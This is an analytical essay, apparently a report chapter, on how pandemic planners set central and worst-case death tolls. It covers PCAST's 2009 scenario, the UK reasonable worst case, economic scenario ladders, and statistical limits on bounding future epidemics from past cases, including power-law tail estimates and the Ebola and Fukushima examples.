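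Researchers did not count deaths from the 2009 pandemic in the same way as deaths from ordinary influenza seasons, so comparing the two needs some care. In *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010) complained that the lack of directly comparable measures was hampering debate about the pandemic's burden. They therefore estimated its deaths with a method similar to the one used for excess deaths in ordinary seasons. Comparisons of 2009 with 1957 and 1968 have the same problem.

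Journalists mostly wrote about the top of each range. *Half of Americans Could Contract Swine Flu This Season* (Bond, 2009) opened with "up to 90,000" deaths and up to half the population infected. Scientific American's *More than half of U.S. may get H1N1 this fall and winter* exceeded the scenario's maximum of 50% by using the 40–60% range from PCAST's chapter summary. It reported the disclaimer in its second paragraph but left out the lower figure of 30,000 deaths. "May" and "could" kept both headlines accurate, but readers would still have learned only the upper number.

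CDC officials then spent several days explaining the figure. In CBS News' *CDC Distances Itself from Flu Gloom*, Schuchat said of the high-end estimate, "We don't think that's the most likely scenario." CIDRAP reported that Tom Skinner, a CDC spokesman, called it a worst case used only for planning. PCAST had not meant it as a worst case. It listed a more severe scenario separately and pointed out that its own had only a third as many deaths per head as the UK's reasonable worst case. Glen Nowak, CDC's head of media relations, saw another use for the number and said that anything that helped break complacency was "a useful tool".

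This disagreement was partly about wording and partly about the facts. Neergaard (2009) reported in *CDC leery of estimates about swine flu's toll* that Thomas Frieden, CDC's director, said the country would not see that kind of number "if the virus doesn't change". PCAST's figures already assumed that the virus would not change, so Frieden was rejecting the top of the range under the same assumption, and he was right.

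Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who helped prepare the report, thought the numbers were probably on the high side. Discover's *This Week in Swine Flu* quotes him as saying that the most likely number of deaths was lower than 90,000. New data had arrived since the calculations from the southern hemisphere, where the virus seemed to be fading. Lipsitch and PCAST could both be right, because he was talking about the most likely outcome and PCAST had offered "a reasonable model for planning". Leung and Nicoll (2010) concluded in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response* that public messages should not confuse what could happen with what is most likely to happen.

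### A range around a single pandemic

The US government's 2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment gives low, best and high estimates of 77,000, 154,000 and 230,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic. All three reflect "a broad 1957-like pandemic scenario". The team held the attack rate at 25% and multiplied it by case fatality ratios of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The range therefore describes how bad another pandemic like that of 1957 might be, before any countermeasures. It doesn't bound the deaths from the next pandemic, because it leaves out most of the uncertainty about whether that pandemic will be like 1957.

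Only two of the eight pandemics in the table above fall inside the range of estimated deaths. The 2009 pandemic, then the most recent, killed less than a sixth as many people as the low estimate. A repeat of 1918 would kill almost nine times as many as the high estimate. The range for economic losses ends at $180 billion, but a Congressional Budget Office study cited in the chapter implies a loss of $625 billion in a 1918-type pandemic.

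The team knew this, and in the same chapter the SNRA presents a model with much wider ranges. The case fatality ratio varies from 0.02%, as in 2009, to 2%, as in 1918, and is as likely to fall between 0.02% and 0.2% as between 0.2% and 2%. The attack rate varies from 20% to 31.6%. The resulting estimates range from 12,300 to 1.94 million deaths, with a median of 154,000.

In this model the 1957-like pandemic is a good central case, since its best estimate is the median. But the range around it, from 77,000 to 230,000 deaths, contains only about a fifth of the modelled outcomes, with about 37% below it and 42% above. The team cautioned that the model represents uncertainty and not known frequencies, but found it "surprising and somewhat disturbing" how closely it matched three centuries of pandemics. Some of that match was inevitable, because the team took the model's extremes from 2009 and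 1918, which are also the mildest and worst of the eight pandemics.

The labels are also confusing. The chapter opens by describing "a severe outbreak", but its notes place the scenario between the upper part of "mild" and "middle". A separate table gives the chance of a severe pandemic as about 10%, without a death toll. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that 230,000 deaths was the worst case planners had to consider.

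### One figure or several

The practical argument for treating one past case as central is that planners need a single figure to budget for. A hospital, for example, has to order a specific number of ventilators. In 2009, PCAST worried that uncertainty was delaying planning. It argued that if federal, state and local bodies shared a few specific scenarios, they could check their capacity against the same events and would be less likely to make hasty decisions later.

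Its intensive care figures show the benefit. The United States had 20 intensive care beds per 100,000 people, and about 80% were normally occupied, which left four free. At the peak of the scenario, influenza patients would need 10 to 25. Even the lowest figure was more than twice the number available, so hospitals could see the problem without knowing exactly how bad the pandemic would be. But hospital admissions turned out to be less than a third of the scenario's minimum. If the need for intensive care fell in the same proportion, about three beds per 100,000 would have been enough at the peak. A milder scenario with numbers would have shown planners that a national shortage was possible but far from certain.

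When officials need a single figure, the right one depends on how they will use it. To compare hazards by average deaths per year, they need the average outcome, which is well above the median when death tolls are skewed. At one pandemic every 30 years, the 2015 assessment's best estimate of 154,000 deaths comes to about 5,100 a year. The average outcome in the wider SNRA model is about 394,000 deaths, or 13,100 a year. Using the best estimate would therefore make influenza look less than half as deadly as using the model's average.

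The main drawback of naming a central case is that people overlook the other scenarios. PCAST described four alternatives to its central case: a milder pandemic, one with widespread resistance to the antiviral drug Tamiflu, a more severe one, and a delayed one in which vaccine arrived before the peak. It did not estimate deaths for any of them. The milder scenario allowed for the possibility that officials had missed many mild infections in the spring and so overestimated the severity, which is probably what happened. Because PCAST gave no death toll for that scenario, newspapers and hospitals had no lower figure to use.

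The alternative scenarios also called for different decisions. If the wave came late, vaccinating children early could slow the spread. If the virus became deadlier, it might make sense to use the vaccine widely before trials were complete. In the main scenario, most people would receive the vaccine too late for it to reduce transmission much, so the priority was to protect high-risk groups quickly. A health department that prepared only for that scenario would not have been ready to vaccinate children early or to use the vaccine widely before trials were complete.

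Planners can avoid choosing a central case in advance. CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) provides four planning scenarios of different severity, with past pandemics for comparison. CDC then makes an initial assessment of severity once a pandemic begins. This suits decisions that can wait for the first data, such as whether to close schools, but is less help with a stockpile, because a government has to choose a single size and buy it years earlier.

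## Setting the upper limit with a reasonable worst case

Planners who buy a stockpile years in advance need an upper limit as well as a central case, because no government can afford to prepare for everything that might happen. In the UK, that limit is the reasonable worst case, which SPI-M, the government's pandemic modelling group, describes as the worst that might realistically happen. It excludes scenarios that are possible in theory but so unlikely that preparing for them would take a disproportionate share of resources.

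### What makes a worst case reasonable

SPI-M's definition sets no minimum probability. Whether a scenario is too improbable to prepare for depends partly on what the preparation would cost, so a government could sensibly stockpile a cheap drug against a pandemic that is too unlikely to justify building hospitals.

The scenario also has to describe the consequences of a bad pandemic in enough detail for each public service to plan. In the influenza version, 4% of the sick need hospital treatment, and a quarter of those need intensive care. In the peak weeks, 17–20% of workers are absent because they are ill or looking after sick children.

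A pandemic can be worse than the reasonable worst case. SPI-M accepts that one could kill more than the 2.5% of the sick that its scenario assumes. The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed 50–60% of the people known to have caught it, though SPI-M expects that an H5N1 pandemic would be towards the top of the historical range and not far above it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic*, an entry in the national risk assessment, gives the same death toll as the 2019 edition but includes a variation in which 10% of the sick die. That would mean 3.28 million deaths, four times as many as in the reasonable worst case.

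The reasonable worst case is also not a high percentile, meaning a figure that outcomes exceed with a known probability, such as one time in twenty. The department puts the chance of its scenario at 1–2% a year, but adds that this likelihood is for a pandemic like that of 1918. At SPI-M's rates for 1918, such a pandemic would kill 328,000 people in the population the department used, while the department's scenario has 820,000 deaths. The stated probability is therefore for a pandemic with two-fifths as many deaths as the scenario.

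SPI-M also states that the reasonable worst case is not a prediction, and expects most pandemics to be less severe and less widespread.

### How planners reach 750,000 deaths

The figure of 750,000 deaths comes from applying the scenario's two rates, 50% of people falling ill and 2.5% of those dying, to a population of 60 million. The 2019 figure of 820,000 comes from applying the same rates to a population of 65.6 million, so the increase is due only to the larger population.

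No past pandemic had both rates. The table applies SPI-M's highest estimates for each pandemic to 60 million people. For 1889, the case fatality ratio is the top of Hallett's range.

| Pandemic | Clinical attack rate | Case fatality ratio | Deaths among 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 50% | 0.28% | 84,000 |
| 1918 | 25% | 2% | 300,000 |
| 1957 | 30% | 0.2% | 36,000 |
| 1968 | 35% | 0.4% | 84,000 |
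| 2009 | 10% | 0.01% | 600 |
| Reasonable worst case | 50% | 2.5% | 750,000 |

The scenario has two and a half times as many deaths as a repeat of 1918, and most of the difference comes from the attack rate. Doubling the 1918 attack rate to 50% raises the death toll from 300,000 to 600,000, and increasing the case fatality ratio from 2% to 2.5% adds the remaining 150,000. The 1889 pandemic is the only one in the table with an attack rate of 50%, and SPI-M considers records from before the twentieth century hard to interpret.

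The planners' third pessimistic choice was about timing. SPI-M's planning profile resembles the second wave of the 1918–19 pandemic in London, with about 22% of cases in each peak week. If half the population falls ill in a single wave, 11% falls ill in one week, or 6.6 million people out of 60 million. In the national records of past pandemics, deaths are less concentrated, with at most 17% in the worst week. The department's later entry allows for up to three waves, but only one could reach the scenario's peak of 10–12% newly ill in each of two successive weeks. Three such peaks would make more people ill than the scenario's total.

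Officials knew that high rates of illness and death were unlikely to occur together. The Department of Health's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)*, an earlier entry in the national assessment, warns that combining the two can be "misleading", but still recommends using 750,000 deaths for national planning.

The probability of the combination depends on whether the two rates are related. Suppose planners choose each rate so that one pandemic in ten would exceed it. If the rates are independent, one pandemic in a hundred would exceed both. If the viruses that spread most widely also tend to be milder, the chance is lower. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that many virologists instinctively believe in such a trade-off, but that nobody has firmly established it.

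The death toll is more likely than the combination planners used to reach it, because other combinations can produce the same toll. A virus that made 30% of people ill and killed 5% of those who fell ill would cause 900,000 deaths in a population of 60 million, even though its attack rate is far below the scenario's. Both departments warn that pandemics significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case are possible. One version of the influenza entry, the Department of Health's *Disease*, charts likelihood and impact, with symbols for the reasonable worst case and for an upper and a lower range.

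### Lower planning levels

The Department of Health also gave local planners a less severe figure, telling them to prepare for up to 300,000 additional deaths across the UK in 15 weeks. This is 40% of the national figure and exactly what the 1918 rates give for 60 million people. The department does not explain the figure by those rates, and several other combinations give similar totals. SPI-M modelled attack rates of 25%, 35% and 50%. Multiplying each by a range of case fatality ratios gives the following numbers of deaths in a population of 60 million.

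| Clinical attack rate | 0.2% of the sick die | 1% die | 1.5% die | 2.5% die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 225,000 | 375,000 |
| 35% | 42,000 | 210,000 | 315,000 | 525,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 |

The reasonable worst case is the highest figure. A middle level of 210,000 to 315,000 deaths corresponds to an attack rate of 35%, the highest SPI-M gives for a twentieth-century pandemic, and a case fatality ratio between those of the 1968 and 1918 pandemics. A pandemic about as lethal as that of 1957 would cause 30,000 to 60,000 deaths.

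The Department of Health and Social Care's lower-level scenario is a moderate pandemic based on those of 1957 and 1968, with 65,600 deaths and an annual likelihood of 2%. That death toll does not match the department's assumptions that 32.5% of the population falls ill and 0.2% of the sick die, which give about 42,600 deaths. To reach 65,600, the case fatality ratio would have to be about 0.3%.

Of these lower levels, the moderate pandemic shows what planners should expect more often, while 300,000 deaths is the most they asked local services to prepare for. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), Dame Deirdre Hine's review of the UK's response to swine flu, recommended that ministers decide how many deaths to plan for and identified the management of additional deaths as needing more work. Scientists' estimates of how likely each level is cannot settle how much spare mortuary space is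 worth paying for.

### The economists' ladders

Economists have estimated the cost of a pandemic using sets of increasingly severe scenarios, each based on a past pandemic. *The Global Costs of an Influenza Pandemic* (McKibbin and Sidorenko, 2007) runs four scenarios through a model of the world economy with 20 countries or regions and six sectors in each. In the model, a pandemic reduces the workforce, raises business costs, turns consumers away from services that involve contact with other people, and leads investors to move money out of the worst-hit countries.

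| Scenario | Based on | US case fatality ratio | Deaths worldwide | UK deaths | Loss of UK GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1968 | 0.023% | 1.4 million | 7,600 | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 1957 | 0.23% | 14 million | 76,000 | 2.4% |
| Severe | 1918, lower estimates | 1.17% | 71 million | 380,000 | 5.8% |
| Ultra | 1918, higher estimates | 2.33% | 142 million | 759,900 | 11.1% |

*Global Macroeconomic Consequences of Pandemic Influenza* (McKibbin and Sidorenko, 2012), a set of slides on the same model, lists the case fatality ratios and an attack rate of 30% for the United States. The economists adjusted deaths in other countries for air travel, population density and the quality of health care, which makes the British death rate almost twice the American one. The highest estimate of British deaths is very close to the government's 750,000, but mostly by coincidence, because the government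 assumed a much higher attack rate and did not use the economists' multiplier.

The ultra scenario stays within the estimates for the 1918 pandemic, though its name suggests something worse. The slides give American attack rates of 10–40% for 1918 and case fatality ratios of 0.2–4%. A pandemic with the highest value of each would kill 1.6% of the population, more than twice the 0.7% in the ultra scenario.

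The milder scenarios match their pandemics less closely. Hine puts the combined worldwide deaths from the 1957 and 1968 pandemics at between 1 million and 4 million. Doubling the higher figure, as a rough allowance for population growth, gives 8 million for both pandemics, yet the moderate scenario alone has 14 million. The death tolls rise by fixed multiples from one scenario to the next, first tenfold, then fivefold, then twofold. The past pandemics therefore provide the scenarios' labels and approximate order more than their exact death tolls.

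The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used two scenarios. In the mild one, which resembles the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, CBO estimates that 75 million Americans would be infected and about 100,000 would die. In the severe one, based on 1918, 90 million would be infected and 2 million would die, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The newspaper also reported that CBO put the annual chance of such a pandemic at less than a third of 1%. As in the US plan of 2005, the scenarios differ far more in deaths than in cases.

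CBO's *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2006) puts the loss of US output at about 1% of GDP in the mild case and 4.25% in the severe one. It compares the severe case with the 5.5% loss in McKibbin and Sidorenko's "ultra" scenario, not the 3% loss in their "severe" scenario. This comparison is reasonable because CBO's severe scenario and their ultra scenario both have about 2 million American deaths, while their severe scenario has about half as many.

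An upper limit on deaths does not set an upper limit on economic losses, because economists who agree on the number of deaths can still disagree widely about the cost. CBO describes a study by Steven James and Timothy Sargent, who examined economic data from past pandemics and estimated that influenza reduced US output by only about 0.5% in 1918. They expected a pandemic with similar mortality to reduce Canadian output by 0.3–1.1%, and thought this would be typical of advanced economies.

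Neither set of scenarios goes beyond the severity of 1918. CBO notes that some medical experts thought the worst case could be much worse than its severe scenario, especially if H5N1 began to spread efficiently between people and stayed as lethal. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on research into a modern 1918-like pandemic, quotes a similar caution from the researchers, who observed that many experts use 1918 as their upper limit. The researchers also thought better medical care might reduce the toll in richer countries. The British variation with 3.28 million deaths goes beyond 1918, but the department left it outside the reasonable worst case.

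### The missing countermeasures

The British influenza scenario leaves out countermeasures. Similarly, according to the World Bank, McKibbin and Sidorenko's scenarios assume that efforts to limit the spread of the disease work no better than in past epidemics.

Countermeasures could greatly reduce the number of deaths. For a pandemic like that of 1918, SPI-M expected a combination of antiviral drugs for patients' households, limited school closures and antibiotics to halve the attack rate and reduce deaths by 80–90%. For a more extensive pandemic, it still expected deaths to fall by more than 80%. A reduction of that size would lower the reasonable worst case from 750,000 deaths to fewer than 150,000. In the Department of Health and Social Care's variation with antiviral treatment alone, the case fatality ratio falls from 2.5% to 1%, and the death toll from 820,000 to 328,000.

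SPI-M's estimates assume that patients receive antivirals within 24 hours of their first symptoms and that almost everyone takes up the treatment promptly. Neither happened in 2009. Only 42% of the patients whom GPs examined were seen within 48 hours of falling ill, and vaccination had reached only about 40% of the identified risk groups by the end of the epidemic. Planners therefore had good reason not to subtract the full benefit of antivirals and vaccination in advance.

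A scenario without countermeasures is also the right baseline for judging them. SPI-M compared no intervention with eight combinations of drugs, vaccines and school closures at each of its three attack rates. But if the baseline uses death rates from 1918, those rates reflect a world without antibiotics and include the effect of whatever people did at the time to protect themselves.

The risk assessment uses the 820,000 deaths as the impact of the risk, and planners use that figure to decide which capabilities the country needs. The Department of Health and Social Care's list includes surveillance, stockpiles, extra health care capacity, plans for excess deaths, and communications to encourage social distancing, but not mass testing or contact tracing. According to the earlier entry, nobody could rely on local measures against the spread to buy time.

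### One disease standing for all

Planners had a scenario for a national pandemic only for influenza, so they had to use its upper limit for every disease that might spread as widely. That limit was high enough for Covid-19 if we count only deaths. But this comparison makes the scenario look better than it was, because lockdowns and vaccines reduced the official Covid-19 toll, while the scenario leaves out the effect of any response.

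The other details of the scenario are harder to apply to other diseases. The department assumed that people would develop symptoms one to three days after infection, which leaves little time to trace their contacts. It planned for waves of about 15 weeks and for treatment with antivirals that work against influenza but not coronaviruses. A coronavirus with a longer incubation period could make contact tracing more useful and the antiviral stockpile useless, even if it killed as many people, so planners can't tell from the number of deaths alone what equipment they need.

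The limit on lethality also comes from influenza alone. SPI-M chose 2.5% because the case fatality ratios of past influenza pandemics ranged from about 0.01% to 2%. SARS was much deadlier. If planners had set the limit for all respiratory diseases, they would have had to explain why a disease as lethal as SARS could not spread widely.

### Hine's objection

Some of Hine's interviewees thought that using the most pessimistic value for every quantity in the reasonable worst case made the scenario's likelihood "vanishingly small". The interviewees also generally agreed that the name was unhelpful, because it implies an event that is reasonably likely. Hine accepted that the term was confusing and recommended reconsidering it, but made no definite recommendation about how to calculate the figure.

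What happened in 2009 supports her concern about the name. When the government published its planning assumptions, England's Chief Medical Officer took great care to tell journalists that the numbers were for planning, not predictions. Some journalists reported them responsibly, but the impression spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. By March 2010 there had been 457 known deaths. The government had revised the assumptions downwards during the pandemic, but many people had already taken the first figure as a forecast.

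Official documents can encourage the same misunderstanding. In its entry, the Department of Health calls the combination of high illness and death rates relatively unlikely, yet scores the risk's likelihood at 4 out of 5, labelled "Medium-High", for a chance of about 1 in 20 over five years. A reader who saw "Medium-High" beside 750,000 deaths could easily conclude that officials expected close to that many. In the later entry the score is 3, and the department explains that it has only shortened the period and that the risk itself has not fallen.

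The public also had no official forecast to compare with the reasonable worst case, and a better name for it would not have provided one. Hine found that once the first wave had provided enough data, the modellers' figures for the second wave were very accurate. The government never used these figures in public because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions.

She also criticised how governments make decisions in an emergency. When they lack information, she wrote, they tend to assume the worst case and pay for a response to match. They could instead act on the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course when necessary. She wanted ministers to choose deliberately between these approaches.

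Planners reply that a precautionary figure is meant to be pessimistic. SPI-M argues that preparing for the reasonable worst case gives planners a high probability of meeting the demands of whatever pandemic occurs. Hine herself judged the preparations before 2009 to be good value, since vaccination is cheap compared with the lives it saves. The UK had arranged to buy up to 132 million doses, and most of the money would have been well spent in a severe pandemic. Her report also shows that precaution can become expensive when contracts can't be ended early. One manufacturer agreed to let the government end its contract early, but another refused, which made it harder to cut back once the pandemic turned out to be mild.

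SPI-M's argument works for a stockpile, because a stockpile large enough for a severe pandemic is also large enough for a mild one. It works less well for services that never had the capacity to meet the reasonable worst case. Local planners prepared for 300,000 deaths, and the Department of Health and Social Care expected 820,000 deaths to completely overwhelm the national arrangements for handling the dead.

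## How far a few past cases can bound the next one

Planners who use the mildest and worst of their past cases as bounds can calculate how likely the next event is to fall outside them. They only have to assume that the past events and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They don't need to know anything about viruses or fit a curve to the death tolls.

### The coverage of a range

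Suppose planners have n past events, and no two events are exactly the same size. If the order in which events occur carries no information about their sizes, each of the n + 1 events, including the next one, is equally likely to be the largest. The next event therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being larger than all the past ones and, by the same argument, a 1/(n + 1) chance of being smaller than all of them. Together, these give a 2/(n + 1) chance that it falls outside the past range. The coverage of the range, meaning the chance that it contains the next event, is 1 − 2/(n + 1).

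| Past cases | Next exceeds the largest | Next falls outside the range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 11% | 22% | 78% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| 39 | 2.5% | 5% | 95% |

The next influenza pandemic has a 20% chance of being worse than all four since 1918 and a 40% chance of falling outside their range of severity. A range that would contain the next case 95% of the time requires 39 past cases, which would take about 1,000 to 1,300 years to collect at three or four pandemics a century. Planners who only want an upper limit that holds 95% of the time need 19 cases.

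Many plans have to last for more than one event. The chance that the worst of the next m events exceeds the worst of the past n is m/(n + m). If planners use the worst of four past pandemics as their upper limit, there is a one in three chance that at least one of the next two pandemics will exceed it, and an even chance that at least one of the next four will.

The eight pandemics in the 2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment allow a rough test of the rule. Starting with the third, we can compare each pandemic's death toll, scaled for population, with the range of the earlier ones. On average, 2.4 of the six should fall outside that range. Three did, because 1889 and 1918 were worse than all the earlier pandemics and 2009 was milder. Using the lower of the two death rates for 1889 reduces the count to two. Six comparisons are too few to confirm the rule, but both counts are close to the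 expected 2.4.

The 20% figure for four pandemics is an average over all the sets of four that history might have produced. The true chance of exceeding the worst of the four is lower if that pandemic was unusually severe, and higher if all four happened to be mild. Planners may suspect that the 1918 pandemic was unusually severe, but they need evidence from outside the four cases to show it.

### How large a new record can be

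The coverage rule gives the chance of a new record without giving its size. To estimate the size, planners have to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, the part that describes rare and very large events. A common choice is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law, in which the probability that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

for every x above some minimum size u. The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large events.

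Suppose the old record is M. The chance that a new record is at least twice as large is P(X > 2M) divided by P(X > M), which equals 2^(−α). Both u and M cancel out, so this chance doesn't depend on the size of the old record. The average size of a new record is αM/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1 or less.

| Tail exponent α | New record at least double the old | At least ten times the old | Average size of a new record |
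|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0.1% | 1.5 times the old |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | twice the old |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | infinite |
| 0.71 | 61% | 19% | infinite |
| 0.62 | 65% | 24% | infinite |
| 0.344 | 79% | 45% | infinite |

With four past cases and α = 1, the next event has a 20% chance of being worse than all of them and a 10% chance of being at least twice as bad as the worst. A planner who adds a 100% safety margin to the worst past case therefore halves the chance that the next event is worse than they prepared for. With α = 3, the same margin would reduce that chance from 20% to 2.5%.

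No epidemic can be infinitely large. An infinite average means that the average of the recorded cases never settles as more are added, because eventually one event outweighs most of the earlier ones. Planners then can't use the average of past death tolls as an estimate.

### Estimates for epidemics

The last three exponents in the table come from studies of real epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19, then in its first months. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for about two-fifths of all the deaths on the list.

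Cirillo and Taleb (2020) fitted a tail to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and found an exponent of about 0.62, which implies an infinite average. Since a disease cannot kill more people than there are, they treated the infinite average as an artefact. They transformed the death tolls so that the world population, 7.7 billion, became infinity, fitted the tail on that scale, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000, compared with 13.9 million for the average of the recorded tolls. The difference represents epidemics that are possible but have not happened yet.

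Contrary to much of the planning described so far, Cirillo and Taleb argued that when tails are this heavy, uncertainty about the inputs easily invalidates both point estimates and scenario analyses. They said governments should base precautions on extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest sea levels.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) found a similar exponent, 0.71, for a different measure: intensity, which is an epidemic's deaths per year as a share of the world population. It used 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with known death tolls for 182 of them, and stopped in 1945 to exclude epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended.

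The gap between 0.62 and 0.71 means little because it is well within the estimation error. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the inverse of α at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and the corresponding estimate from Marani and colleagues was 1.40. The choice between measuring an event by its number of deaths and by its intensity matters more. HIV/AIDS is one of the largest events on Cirillo and Taleb's list, with 30 million deaths, but those deaths are spread over decades. A health service planning for its worst month needs the intensity, while a government estimating total loss of life needs the number of deaths.

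The two teams also treated time differently. Cirillo and Taleb estimated how large an epidemic would be if one happened, but not how often epidemics happen. Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of intensities stayed the same for four centuries but let the number of epidemics per year vary, and it varied ninefold. By their estimate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would happen about once in 91 years at the rate of that period, and once in 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years for the second figure. The interval is narrow because it covers only errors in the historical death tolls and leaves out the chance that a different four centuries would have produced different epidemics.

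Neither team showed that the tail must be a power law. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted them equally well. A log-normal has a finite average. When he simulated 72 epidemics from it, the results passed the graphical checks for heavy tails that Cirillo and Taleb had used. A true power law would have a stable exponent, but his power-law fit gave an exponent of 0.344 above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above about 360,000, and more than 1 for the very largest epidemics.

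Corral showed how much depends on this choice by estimating the average final death toll of epidemics that kill at least a million people. The average is 21 million for the 18 past epidemics of that size, 109 million under the log-normal (a figure he thought exaggerated), and infinite under the power law. For planners worried about a new record, the two fits differ less on how far it might exceed the old one. If an epidemic kills more people than the Black Death, the chance that it kills at least twice as many as the Black Death did is 59% under his log-normal and 79% under his power law. The fits differ more at ten times the Black Death's toll, where the chances are 15% and 45%.

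Corral also described a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. The outbreak stays small if R is below 1, and either dies out early by luck or keeps growing if R is above 1. Outbreak sizes follow a power law, with an exponent of 1/2, only when R is exactly 1. Large epidemics may end up near an R of 1 because people react to them and push R down. Corral called this picture highly idealised and did not count it as evidence about the actual record.

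Corrections to the historical data may matter more than refinements to the fitted curve. Corral noted that the list Cirillo and Taleb used contains only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and 11 since 2008, which reflects record-keeping more than disease. He also found ten Spanish epidemics with over 10,000 deaths that are missing from it. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, but this cannot correct for a list that systematically omits smaller and older epidemics.

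### How often the next one comes

Planners face the same shortage of cases when they estimate frequency. In its risk assessment, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care put the annual chance of an influenza pandemic at 3–4%, because three occurred in the twentieth century and four in the past hundred years.

If pandemics arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number in a century follows a Poisson distribution, and planners can calculate which rates are compatible with seeing three. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.8% a year, or from one pandemic every 160 years to one every 11. There would be a 2.5% chance of three or more pandemics in a century at the lower rate, and the same chance of three or fewer at the upper rate. Four pandemics in a century give an interval of 1.1% to 10.2%.

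The best estimate of 3% a year implies a 26% chance of at least one pandemic in the next decade, and the ends of the interval imply 6% and 58%. A health minister might reasonably leave preparations to a successor if the chance were 6%, but that would be hard to justify if it were 58%.

The interval is even wider for severe pandemics, because the department's estimate of 1–2% a year for its worst case is based only on the 1918 pandemic. One event in a hundred years is compatible with any rate from 0.025% to 5.6% a year, or from once in 4,000 years to once in 18 years.

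Multiplying the chance that an event occurs by the chance that it is worse than past ones gives the chance of a new record. If a pandemic has a 4% chance of arriving next year and a 20% chance of being worse than any of the last four, the chance of a record pandemic next year is 0.8%. Uncertainty about the frequency alone widens that estimate to a range of 0.2% to 2%. Even this range is too narrow if the underlying rate changes over time, as Marani and colleagues found for epidemics in general.

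### Ebola and Fukushima

When an Ebola epidemic began in West Africa in 2013, the disease had been known since 1976. Cirillo and Taleb put the epidemic's death toll at 11,000. Their list of epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths contains no earlier Ebola outbreak. If the list is complete for Ebola, the new epidemic killed at least 11 times as many people as any earlier outbreak.

A planner with data on 20 earlier outbreaks would have had an upper limit with about a 95% chance of holding for the next one, but the epidemic would still have been at least 11 times that limit. Fewer than 1% of new records exceed the old one by that factor if the tail exponent is 2, compared with 23% if it is 0.62. The epidemic therefore looks much less surprising if Ebola outbreaks have the same heavy tail as epidemics in general.

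It may also mean that conditions had changed. The Kivu epidemic, which began in 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, killed about 2,000 people, so two outbreaks since 2013 were worse than any before it. Planners would expect this if Ebola had begun to reach places where it spreads more easily. But it would also sometimes happen by chance, and planners can't tell from the death tolls alone which explanation is right.

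Past cases failed to bound one quantity in the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, but nearly bounded another. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the plant. In the foreword to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the agency's head called it the worst accident at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl.

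According to the plant's operator, TEPCO, the ground shook about as strongly as the plant's designers had allowed for. But TEPCO described the tsunami as the largest in Japanese history, so any limit that engineers took from the worst recorded tsunami would have been too low. The designers had considered tsunamis, but an international team that visited in May and June 2011 for the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* concluded that there were "insufficient defence-in-depth provisions for tsunami hazards". Defence in depth means having further layers of protection in case the first one fails. A plant with watertight backup power, for example, depends much less on its engineers' estimate of the wave height.

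TEPCO also had warning from analysis that the assumed tsunami height was too low. According to an IAEA report quoted by the International Business Times, the company took no interim measures when new estimates of the height came out higher, and the regulator did not make it act promptly. Lack of knowledge therefore only partly explains the failure. Once an organisation has built to one limit, accepting evidence for a higher one is expensive, which gives it a reason to doubt that evidence.

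### When past and future are not exchangeable

Everything so far assumes that the next event could have come at any point in the series. If events are steadily getting worse, the probability that the next one will exceed the largest so far is well above 1/(n + 1), and if they are getting milder, it is below 1/(n + 1). It is hard to say whether a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be exchangeable in this sense with the accidents of past technologies, and the same problem arises even with epidemics. Corral doubted that we can learn much about modern epidemics from medieval ones, because diseases now spread differently and governments should be better at containing them.

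Population growth raises a more basic problem, because planners have to decide whether to treat the number of deaths or the share of the population killed as exchangeable. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, the Antonine plague of the second century killed 7.5 million people and the 1918 influenza killed 58.5 million, but the Antonine plague killed a larger share of the world population. Scaled to the population of 2020, it would kill 283 million people and the 1918 influenza 194 million. If the shares are exchangeable, the numbers of deaths are not, because the same share amounts to more deaths as the population grows. Corral also questioned the scaling, asking why one should divide the deaths from the plague of Athens by the population of the world when the disease could only have reached part of it.

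Exchangeability can also fail because planners chose the cases. If they leave out mild pandemics, as SPI-M did with 2009, the coverage rule applies only to the next pandemic severe enough to be included. The next pandemic, whatever its severity, is more likely to fall below the range than the rule implies.

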